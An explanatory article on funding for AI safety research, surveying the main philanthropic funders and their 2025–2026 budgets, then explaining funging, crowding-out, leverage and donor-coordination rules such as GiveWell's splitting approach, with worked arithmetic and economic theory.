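# Funging and coordination among AI safety funders

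## Who funds AI safety and how a grant gets made

AI safety is the research, policy work and training intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse them or because their makers lose control of them. Governments and AI companies pay for some of it, and private donors pay for much of the rest. There are few enough private donors that they often consider the same projects. When one donor gives to a research group, another may respond by giving the group less and spending the difference on something else, which donors call *funging*. Funders have tried to manage this in several ways, including shared software, lotteries and private talks, and critics have compared the results to a cartel.

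Donors use *room for more funding* to mean the amount a project could still use before a further dollar does too little to be worth giving. A lab that wants four new researchers at $250,000 each, and has the money for one, has room for another $750,000, provided the fourth hire is worth the money. Funders disagree about such judgments, so two of them can estimate different amounts of room for the same lab.

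The *marginal grant* is the last grant a funder thinks worth making, and the first it would cut if its budget shrank. If a foundation ranks twenty proposals and can afford twelve, the twelfth is its marginal grant. The quality of that grant changes over time. In global health, where funders quantify their standards, the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its threshold in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest funder of AI safety, lowered its threshold from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. A lower threshold lets in weaker grants, so an extra dollar in that funder's budget achieves less than it did before.

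A gift's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to a training course that another funder would otherwise have paid for in full. The course runs either way, so the donor's effect is whatever the other funder does with the $50,000 it kept.

A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity. The donor gives money or shares to the account, takes any tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from it later. An engineer could put shares into one in 2026 and recommend the first grant in 2029.

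### The main funders

The figures below come from the November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund runs a website where projects post public requests for money. It also makes grants, so it has its own row.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
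| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish foundation that pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
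| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that makes small, fast grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about 10 |
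| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Sum of the rows | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share was $409 million of $566 million, or 72 percent, in 2025. For 2026 it comes to $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or 54 percent. The share fell even though Coefficient more than doubled its giving, because all other funders combined went from about $157 million to $852 million.

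Neither percentage is very reliable beyond its first digit. Some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot makes grants; AISTOF pays for some projects through Manifund; and the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Some donors also contribute to several of the funders listed. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and was listed for about $5 million of Lightcone's, so his and Tuna's fortune probably provides a slightly larger share than the Coefficient row shows.

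Many of the entries are estimates. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November 1. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's 2026 share rises to 62 percent. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.

Coefficient's total depends on what is counted. Manifund added up two public grant lists to reach $409 million for 2025, whereas Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. With $351 million in the table, the 2025 share is 69 percent. The same post puts 2026 on track for over $1 billion, not counting biosecurity, but a Coefficient Giving job advertisement describes around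 $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. If $150 million of that billion went to biosecurity, the 2026 share would be almost exactly half. Coefficient therefore probably directed about 70 percent of the funding in 2025 and between 50 and 60 percent in 2026.

### How a project finds money

Outsiders tend to picture projects getting grants through open applications. Manifund reports that BlueDot offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and decides in five days on average. The GTR fund asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days. SFF works in annual rounds. Applications for its 2026 main round closed on April 22, and it published its recommendations on September 30. The odds can be poor. A small programme hosted by Manifund, grantmaking.ai, funded 33 of the 581 applications it received in its first round.

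Six funders in the table accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8 percent of the total.

In a *request for proposals*, the funder picks the subject and invites bids. Schmidt Sciences ran three in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the safety of systems with many AI agents. Decisions on the first two were due that summer, but by November 1 Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from any of the three. Coefficient has an open request for training programmes, events and similar work, and promises decisions within three months.

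Most of the money comes from funders that seek out grants themselves. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find their grants mainly through their own research, and Macroscopic leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described its process in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Staff respond to proposals and renew past grants, aiming to make the best groups much larger. They also create grantees by identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder to fill it, and helping the founder start quickly. Creating grantees takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to free up time for it.

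AI safety grants can be very large, and funders can decide on them quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. One of its staff members investigates a grant, which now typically needs active approval from only one other person.

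Coefficient says staff time limits its giving more than money does. In advertising jobs there, Muehlhauser wrote that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF was not persuaded. The commenter named five organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, and asked why they still had funding gaps if a funder had money to spare. Muehlhauser answered that a good group may want to depend less on Coefficient, or may have uses for money that fall below Coefficient's bar. It may also have gained room for more funding only after its last grant, be waiting in the queue, or have already won a large grant that the commenter had not heard about. An outside donor usually cannot tell which explanation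 is true, and the counterfactual effect of a gift depends on it.

Advisers help donors decide where to give. Longview designs giving strategies for donors who give at least $1 million a year and recommends grants to them. Coefficient does similar work alongside its grantmaking for Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that Coefficient was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety and invited anyone who gives $250,000 a year or more to get in touch. Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

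Coefficient Giving also claimed that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in AI safety. One reason it gave was that some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, do not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient made this estimate in a piece meant to recruit donors, and before the large budgets of 2026, which may have changed how cost-effective the marginal grant is.

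A project may get money through several of these routes at once. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters, along with a Georgetown University research center and an industry-backed fund. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Each funder of such a group has to guess how much the others will give.

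### Why coordination became pressing in 2026

In 2025 a small donor could mostly tell whether a project would be funded anyway by asking what Coefficient planned to do. A year later there were more funders to consider, with far more money. Lightcone Commons and the GTR fund had launched, BlueDot had begun to make grants at scale, the OpenAI Foundation had entered the field, and the total in Manifund's table had more than tripled. Still larger sums seemed to be on the way from employees of AI companies, most of whom have never run a foundation. Muehlhauser wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, as gifts and investments, within several years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, predicted that by default such donors would pick safe and obvious recipients, hold on to much of the money for a long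 time, and waste some of it by not coordinating with other funders. Mowshowitz is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which charges a fee for solving these problems, but others in the field share his concern.

The largest expected source is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) cites TechCrunch estimates that other employees have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion by matching those pledges, three to one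 for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that groups associated with AI safety and effective altruism would be likely recipients, but nobody knows how the money will be split between causes. If only 5 percent of the staff pledges and the match went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion, about twice the table's total for 2026.

Little of this money is available yet. Staff could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on listing day. They may sell another 35 percent after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026), and after that most of them must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that the next release, of up to 303 million shares, is due on December 15, and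 that the co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026), based on the prospectus before final pricing, lists larger releases of up to 1.7 billion shares after the 2026 annual results and up to 3 billion more after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that is sooner. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, KSL reports.

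The value of the pledges has swung widely. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and fell below the listing price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They touched a low of $73.85 and were back at about $106 on November 30, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), which had not confirmed that day's closing price. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match staff pledges, worth about $41 billion at the low and about $58 billion at $106. The difference is more than nine times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

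OpenAI's employees, by contrast, have no public market for their shares, and the company has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). But they have been able to raise cash. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026. In November 2025, after an 18-month delay, the company had also opened a window for them to donate shares to charity, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

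Existing funders are already changing their plans in anticipation of gifts that may arrive late or shrink. Coefficient Giving says it does not know how much new money will appear or when, but that it is spending faster now, partly to give organizations time to hire and grow before the money comes. Astralis, by contrast, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that his organization might grow a lot, but added, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role."

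## Funging: how one grant displaces another

GiveWell derives the word *funging* from *fungibility*, the property that makes one dollar interchangeable with another.

The *funging rate*, f, is the share of a gift that other funders offset by reducing their own support for the same project. Say a foundation plans to give a research group $300,000. An outside donor then gives the group $100,000, and the foundation cuts its grant to $260,000. The foundation has offset $40,000 of the $100,000, so f is 0.4. The group has $60,000 more than it would otherwise have had, and the foundation has $40,000 to spend elsewhere. The group would have gained the full $100,000 if f were 0, and nothing if f were 1.

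### The value of a partly funged gift

The outside donor in this example has paid for two things: some extra work at the research group, and whatever the foundation does with the money it kept. The foundation will presumably spend that money on its marginal grant. So each dollar of the gift has this value:

value per dollar = (1 − f) × value at the project + f × value of the other funder's marginal grant

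To use the formula, a donor needs rough estimates of how much good a dollar does in each place. For example, a dollar might do 10 units of good at the project and 6 at the other funder's margin. The donor's next-best option, which no other funder would fund, might do 7 units per dollar.

| Funging rate f | Value per dollar of the gift | Compared with the next-best option (7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | better by 3 |
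| 0.25 | 9 | better by 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | better by 1 |
| 0.75 | 7 | equal |
| 1 | 6 | worse by 1 |

The gift is worth 10 − 4f, which exceeds the next-best option's value of 7 only while f is below 0.75. In general, the break-even rate is the project's value minus the next-best option's value, divided by the project's value minus the value of the other funder's marginal grant. If the other funder's budget grows and its marginal grant falls in value from 6 to 5, the break-even rate drops from 0.75 to 0.6.

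The formula assumes that the gift is too small to change any of these values and that the other funder spends what it saves. A funder short of staff may hold the money for a year, in which case the donor should use the value of next year's marginal grant.

Donors rarely know f in advance, and some treat it as a probability. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone else would have paid for the whole project, the expected funging rate is 0.2. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* applies this reasoning to a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would otherwise pay in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65 percent chance in Togo. It also estimates that a displaced dollar does about 14 percent as much good as a dollar spent on the programme. By the formula, a GiveWell dollar is worth 83 percent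 of its face value in Sokoto (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) and 44 percent in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14).

GiveWell's final estimates are about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. Without the funging discounts they would be roughly 36 and 25, so funging accounts for much of the difference between the two places. When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

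Displaced money is probably worth more in AI safety, where the other funder is likely to spend it on the same cause. If, as Coefficient claimed, some grants were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, Good Ventures' marginal dollar did 20 to 50 percent as much good as a dollar in one of those grants. A donor to one of them would have lost 50 to 80 percent of the gift's value if Good Ventures fully offset it, and 25 to 40 percent if f was 0.5.

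### Restricted gifts, government grants and leverage

When a donor restricts a gift to one part of a group's work, the group may move its other money in response. For example, a lab might plan to spend $400,000 of its own funds on interpretability and $600,000 on policy. A donor then gives it $200,000 for interpretability only. The lab honors the restriction but moves $200,000 of its own money from interpretability to policy, so it now spends $400,000 on interpretability and $800,000 on policy. No other funder has reacted, so f is 0 and the lab's budget has grown by the full $200,000, but the donor has in effect paid for policy work. GiveWell has warned for years that restrictions often fail in this way.

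Economists use *crowding-out* for the case where private donors give less to a charity because a government has given it more. The arithmetic is the same as for funging, but governments raise their money through taxes, partly from the same donors. Most donors also do not know how much public money a charity receives, so they can hardly adjust to it, whereas a foundation usually asks to see an applicant's budget.

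*Leverage* is the opposite of funging. A gift draws in money that others would not have given, which makes f negative. If a $100,000 gift persuades a second funder to add $30,000, f is −0.3, and with the values used above the gift is worth 1.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 6, or 11.2 units per dollar. We subtract 0.3 × 6 because the second funder would have done something else with its $30,000. Charities that advertise their leverage usually leave out this subtraction and claim 13 units per dollar.

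Leverage can change how donors rank charities. At the end of 2017, GiveWell began including explicit leverage estimates for every charity it recommended. A deworming charity that draws on government funding then looked 1.2 times as cost-effective as under the old method.

### Hard cases

Funging can happen without any funder deciding to cut a grant. In an online discussion with donors, the director of a Turkish group that works on farmed animals said that in the group's first two years, funders had been willing to give more than it requested. When an individual donated, the group asked the other funders for less, so they gave less because of the donation. A donor who checked with the funders would have missed this, since each could truthfully have said that it had paid everything the group asked for.

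Funging is harder to classify when a gift makes a charity grow. A one-time gift of $25,000 might let a charity hire someone whom its main funder did not think necessary. The next year, the charity has no money for the salary. If the main funder pays it, the gift has drawn in another $25,000, so f is −1 over the two years. If the main funder refuses, the employee leaves and f stays at 0. Funging is therefore most likely at an organization of fixed size, where a surplus this year reduces what it needs next year. A new organization may use the same surplus to grow into something funders want to sustain.

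Some funding gaps last from one year to the next. Suppose a project is $100,000 short in December, and a donor gives it $40,000. In January a large funder reviews the project and pays the remaining $60,000, when it would otherwise have paid the full $100,000. Measured at the end of December, f is 0, but by the end of January it is 1, because the donor has only given the project $40,000 a month earlier. The earlier money can still be useful if the project would otherwise have lost a good candidate in that month. Gaps that carry over also weaken the promise some large funders make to pay only a fixed share of a gap.

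A funging rate must therefore be given for a specific period. Donors should count every later change the gift causes in other people's giving, which usually means looking at least one grant cycle ahead.

### Funging as delegation

If f is 1, the value of the project drops out of the formula, and the gift is worth exactly as much as the other funder's marginal grant. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised donors and consulted for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), pointed out that a small donor can make use of this. The donor picks a project that a large funder has already decided to support, pays part of the cost, and asks the funder to reduce its grant by the same amount. The large funder can then spend that money on whatever it would have funded next, so its staff in effect decide where the donor's money goes.

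This gives small donors a lower bound on how much good they can do. Someone with $1,000 and one evening to decide where to give it can do as much good per dollar as a foundation with a full-time research staff does with its last dollar. Shulman concluded that anyone who gives elsewhere is implicitly claiming to do better than that last dollar, which is a strong claim for an amateur.

Shulman thought the claim was sometimes true, because a very large funder's last dollar may not do much good. If the value of spending in a field grows with the logarithm of the amount spent, then when spending is ten times larger, the next dollar does only a tenth as much good. Large funders also pass up good grants because they lack staff time, fear for their reputation, or do not want a grantee to depend on them. Shulman had steered donors toward groups working on AI risk before Open Philanthropy entered the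 area. He considered this early giving a plausible example of smaller donors doing better than the large funder's last dollar, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

Delegating in this way works only if the large funder planned to give the project at least as much as the donor gives, and then actually cuts its grant. If it forgets to, the project receives more money than the large funder thought it could use well. The lower bound can also change from year to year. Unless good projects have multiplied as fast as Coefficient's budget, Coefficient's last dollar does less good in 2026 than in 2025, and so does a gift that it fully offsets.

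### Donors who rank projects differently

The lower bound is reassuring only to donors who share the large funder's priorities. Suppose a donor wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI and gives to a group campaigning for that. Another funder of the group then cuts its own grant by a fraction f of the gift and spends the savings on technical research that, in the donor's opinion, mainly helps AI companies go faster. If the donor values the campaign at 10 and the research at −2, the gift is worth 10 − 12f. This is less than a next-best option worth 7 once f exceeds 0.25, and negative once f exceeds 0.83.

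A donor to animal charities raised this problem in the discussion that the Turkish director joined. The donor wanted to support reforms that reduce the worst suffering of farmed animals, but worried that the Animal Welfare Fund, a large pooled fund, would then give less to the same charities. The fund's average grant was only a third to a half as good as the best ones by the donor's own values, so full funging would have destroyed half to two-thirds of the gift's value. Someone replied with a small correction, that freed money goes to the fund's borderline grantee, which a donor with unusual values might rate above or below the fund's average.

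The donor also asked whether funging was closer to 0 or 100 percent in practice. The replies were mixed. The head of Legal Impact for Chickens, a young legal charity, had not noticed much funging in two years. She thought each donation made the next one easier to get, because many funders like to see a broad base of donors. She recalled one exception, a small grant that her charity lost partly because it had already raised too much. Another participant noted that the Animal Welfare Fund asks applicants what would happen without its money, which suggests that it tries to avoid paying for things others would cover. Charities' accounts are imperfect evidence of funging, because charities rarely know what a funder would have given them in other circumstances.

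One way to avoid funging is to give where large funders do not, but they may have had good reasons to stay away. Participants in the discussion mentioned Healthier Hens, a charity that had scaled down for lack of money, and the donor wondered whether the funders knew something that outsiders did not.

In *GiveWell*, a critique of that organization's advice to donors, Hoffman argued that people who do not think they are extremely special should not worry much about crowding out others. In the formula, if other donors spend their money about as well as you do, the two values are close and f hardly matters. This is a fair answer to a donor who assumes that displaced money is wasted, but it works less well for money at the margin. A funder that would have supported the project presumably ranks it above its marginal grant, so some value is lost even by that funder's own judgment.

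### The economists' neutrality result

Economists worked out a strict version of funging decades before AI safety had funders. They study *public goods*, such as safer AI, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) traces the central result to Peter Warr, who published it in 1983. He showed that moving income between people who voluntarily pay for a public good does not change how much of it they provide, as long as the same people keep contributing. Warr had relied on calculus. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which credits his paper with prompting it, proves a more general theorem.

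The proof assumes that each person has wealth w and takes the total that others give, O, as fixed. The person chooses private spending x and a total amount of the public good G, subject to x + G = w + O, and cannot choose a G below O. Only the sum w + O affects the choice. Suppose an amount t of wealth moves from Alice to Bob, both of whom contribute. If Alice gives t less and Bob gives t more, Alice's wealth has fallen by t but the amount that others give has risen by t, so her sum is unchanged. Bob's sum is likewise unchanged. Neither has a reason to deviate, everyone else faces the same total as before, and G stays the same.

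The result depends on several conditions:

- Everyone whose income changes was contributing before and still contributes afterwards, so nobody can lose more than they had been giving. Larger transfers can turn contributors into non-contributors and change the total.
- People care about how much of the public good there is, and not about who paid for it.
- The transfer does not change relative prices.

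A government that taxes contributors and spends the money on the same public good makes a transfer of this kind, so in the model it crowds out private gifts dollar for dollar. A gift from an outsider differs slightly because it leaves the contributors better off as a group. For a single foundation that supports a project, x is everything else it could fund. An outside gift of one dollar raises O by one dollar, which affects the foundation's choice just as an extra dollar of its own would. If the foundation would put a share s of an extra dollar into the project, the project's total funding rises by s and the foundation cuts its own grant by 1 − s, which is the funging rate.

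A foundation that would put 10 cents of an extra dollar into the project offsets 90 percent of an outside gift. A foundation that considers the project fully funded would put in nothing extra, so it offsets the whole gift. If two identical foundations contribute, each with an s of 0.1, they offset about 95 percent of the gift together, because each also leaves some of the funding to the other.

The theorem extends to several public goods if funders overlap. Faias and colleagues describe an example from Cornes and Itaya in which one person supports only good A, a second supports both A and B, and a third supports only B. If income moves from the first person to the third, the first gives less to A, the third gives more to B, and the second shifts money from B to A until both totals are back where they started. Many AI safety funders support overlapping sets of projects, so in principle a gift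 to one project could displace money at another through a funder the donor has never considered.

Many economists found these conclusions hard to believe. The model also implies that, among a large number of potential donors, only the richest will give, which is false of charities in general. To explain this, James Andreoni suggested in 1989 that people also enjoy the act of giving, a motive he called *warm glow*. For someone with this motive, another person's donation doesn't fully replace their own, so when others give more, they reduce their own giving by less than that amount. In his model, a transfer from one person to another increases total provision only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two.

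Professional grantmakers are supposed to care about results, so they probably fit the original model better than the average donor does. But the model assumes that contributors know each other's plans, and grantmakers often do not. Barbieri and Malueg studied a version in which contributors have private information and showed that crowding-out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one. In theory, then, the funging rate can exceed 1, in which case a gift leaves the project with less money than it would have had otherwise.

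### How much crowding-out researchers have found

Andreoni and Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 American charities over time and found that government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents per dollar. Almost all of the reduction came from charities fundraising less once they had the grant. Few donors seem to have reacted to the grants themselves. The Turkish animal charity likewise asked its funders for less.

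Other studies disagree. De Wit and Bekkers (2016), in *Government support and charitable donations*, collected earlier estimates and found that about two-thirds of them showed crowding-out. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, but in studies of real-world donations it was associated with an increase of about 6 cents. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review for policymakers, finds little evidence of crowding-out. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, examined four types of explanation for why the results vary so much, including economic incentives and the signal that a government grant sends about a charity's quality, and found none of them adequate.

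One plausible reason the methods give different results is that participants in an experiment typically know how much the government has contributed, while ordinary donors usually do not. AI safety funders read budgets and ask applicants who else is paying, so they resemble the experimental participants in this respect. This is a reason to expect more funging among them than the real-world averages suggest, but it is not enough to estimate how much more.

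Nobody appears to have measured a funging rate among AI safety funders. The closest substitutes are GiveWell's estimates in global health, which have very wide ranges. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) reports that adjusting for displaced funding cut the estimated value of the malaria medicine programme in Burkina Faso by about 43 percent, with a middle range of 23 to 64 percent, and that of bed nets in Uganda by about 32 percent, with a range of 14 to 58 percent. GiveWell had not yet checked systematically whether other funders paid for the gaps it left open. It gave $197,000 to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, to ask health ministries and large funders why they had not already paid for such programmes.

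Public grant lists do not show the funging rate among AI safety funders. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants of $112,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz to AI Impacts, a research project. These figures are compatible with any funging rate because they do not show what either man would have given if the other had given nothing. To measure f, researchers would need funders to write down how much they intend to give before they learn of anyone else's gift. The researchers could then compare those amounts with the actual grants.

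## The giver's dilemma and the rules proposed for it

A funder that offsets other people's gifts wants to know their plans, which gives those people a reason to keep quiet. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, called this the *giver's dilemma*. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) illustrates it with two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill the same charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the gap to him and spend her money on something else. Bob can do the same if he learns of her plans first. Each therefore gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to pay.

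Suppose the charity's funding gap is $100,000 and each donor has $100,000. Both think a dollar does 10 units of good at the charity. Each also has a second choice, which does 7 units per dollar by their own values and 3 by the other donor's. The table shows the total good done, in hundreds of thousands of units.

| What happens | By Alice's values | By Bob's values |
|---|---|---|
| Bob fills the gap and Alice funds her second choice | 17 | 13 |
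| Alice fills the gap and Bob funds his second choice | 13 | 17 |
| Each pays half and spends the rest on their second choice | 15 | 15 |
| Neither pays, and both fund their second choices | 10 | 10 |
| Both pay in full, and the surplus does no good | 10 | 10 |

Alice gets 17 if Bob pays the whole cost and 13 if she does, so she loses by announcing her plans first. But if both wait too long, each gets only 10. Karnofsky proposed that they be honest and pay half each. This gives each of them 15, which is only the average of 17 and 13, but it makes honesty safe and avoids the two outcomes worth 10.

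The dilemma arises because Alice and Bob disagree about what to fund next. If they had the same second choice, neither would mind who paid for the first project. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, suggested that donors with similar values should pool their information and choose the second project together.

### A disputed target

GiveWell faced a real version of the problem that year. It was advising Good Ventures, which was giving slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. One of those charities was the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million before extra money became much less useful. A donor who was particularly keen on SCI put the maximum at $8.3 million, and privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million.

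If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors. SCI would have received $6.3 million whether or not the donor gave, so the funging rate would have been 1. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have received $7.3 million and the rate would have been 0. GiveWell set its target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million raised SCI's total by $500,000, a funging rate of 0.5. The donor agreed that this was fair.

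GiveWell thought that ignoring what the donor had told it would be unfair to the other people who relied on its advice. Using all of that information would have penalized the donor for being open, and other donors would have learned to say nothing.

An advantage of the calculation is that it leaves out the donor's preferred maximum of $8.3 million. A commenter, David Barry, tried averaging the two preferred targets, weighted by the $3.3 million that GiveWell was directing and the donor's $1 million. This gave $6.77 million, close to GiveWell's figure. But a donor who claimed that SCI could use $25 million would have raised the target to $4.35 million above GiveWell's figure with a gift of $1 million. Barry preferred to average $6.3 million and $7.3 million, the totals that GiveWell and the donor could each have brought about by knowing more than the other. With the same weights, this gave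 a target of $6.53 million.

GiveWell soon turned the compromise into a general offer in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*. It invited donors who disagreed with one of its targets to email it the size of their gift. GiveWell would then raise the target by half that amount when it decided where to send money that other donors had given it to allocate. It was reluctant to offset a gift just because the donor liked a charity more than GiveWell did, but much more willing when the charity already had as much money as it could use.

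The timing of Good Ventures' grants raised the same problem on a larger scale. Individuals do most of their giving in December. If Good Ventures had waited until they finished, it could have topped each charity up to exactly its target, and individuals' choices between the charities would have made no difference. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the giving season began. GiveWell also avoided publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors could have used them to cancel out each other's gifts. It planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

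### Filling, matching and splitting

A year later, the top charities could use much more money, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considers three ways for a large funder to respond to many small donors:

- **Filling what is left.** The large funder waits until the others have given, then pays the remainder. GiveWell called this the "funging" approach.
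- **Matching.** The large funder gives a dollar for every dollar that the others give.
- **Splitting.** The large funder decides in advance what its fair share of the gap is, and pays that amount whatever the others do.

Suppose a project has a gap of 100 and individuals give 20.

| Rule | Large funder pays | Project receives | Effect of an individual's extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling what is left | 80 | 100 | $0 |
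| Matching | 20 | 40 | $2 |
| Splitting, with a 50 percent share | 50 | 70 | $1 |

Filling removes the risk of a shortfall, but it makes the funging rate 1. GiveWell expected that individuals would eventually stop giving, and Good Ventures would then have to pay the full 100. It thought most individuals would not notice the problem, but it did not want to give advice that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

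Matching gives individuals the strongest incentive, with a funging rate of −1. But the large funder's grants then depend on what individuals happen to like. If individuals neglect a good project, the large funder neglects it too. Open Philanthropy nevertheless used matching in 2023 to support EA Funds, a group of pooled funds.

Splitting makes the funging rate 0, at least within the year. The project will be short of money unless individuals provide the other 50, but the large funder will have covered a substantial part of every important gap.

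GiveWell chose splitting, except for the most valuable gaps, which totaled $24.9 million and which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. It also added up all the gaps that it considered both a good fit for individual donors and clearly better than giving cash to very poor people. It recommended that Good Ventures give either all of the first total or half of the second, whichever was larger. This came to about $44.4 million, which implies that the second total was about $89 million. Good Ventures was to fill the gaps in order of priority until this money ran out, rather than pay half of each one.

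### An economist's view

In May 2016 Karnofsky discussed these rules with Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali thought that filling might cause no trouble for a couple of years. In experiments, people take time to react to new incentives, but their behavior gradually approaches what theory predicts. Donors would eventually realize that their gifts made no difference and might move to less effective charities.

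Ali had not come across splitting before, but he found it defensible. Because the large funder moves first, nobody has to negotiate with thousands of people, and individuals know how much remains for them to raise, which they would not know under matching.

He compared splitting to the *1/n rule*, under which n people who share a goal but cannot talk to each other each do 1/n of the work. If everyone follows the rule, together they do exactly the work needed. GiveWell's 50 percent looks like this rule with an n of 2, counting Good Ventures as one party and all the individuals together as the other. If each of 10,000 individuals counted as a separate party, Good Ventures would owe almost nothing. The rule works only when people agree on who counts as a party, and it gives each party the same share regardless of wealth.

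Ali later added that he knew of no research on GiveWell's exact problem. Economists who design rules for groups mostly focus on what people know privately. They tend to assume the designer can tell everyone how to behave, as long as obeying is in each person's interest.

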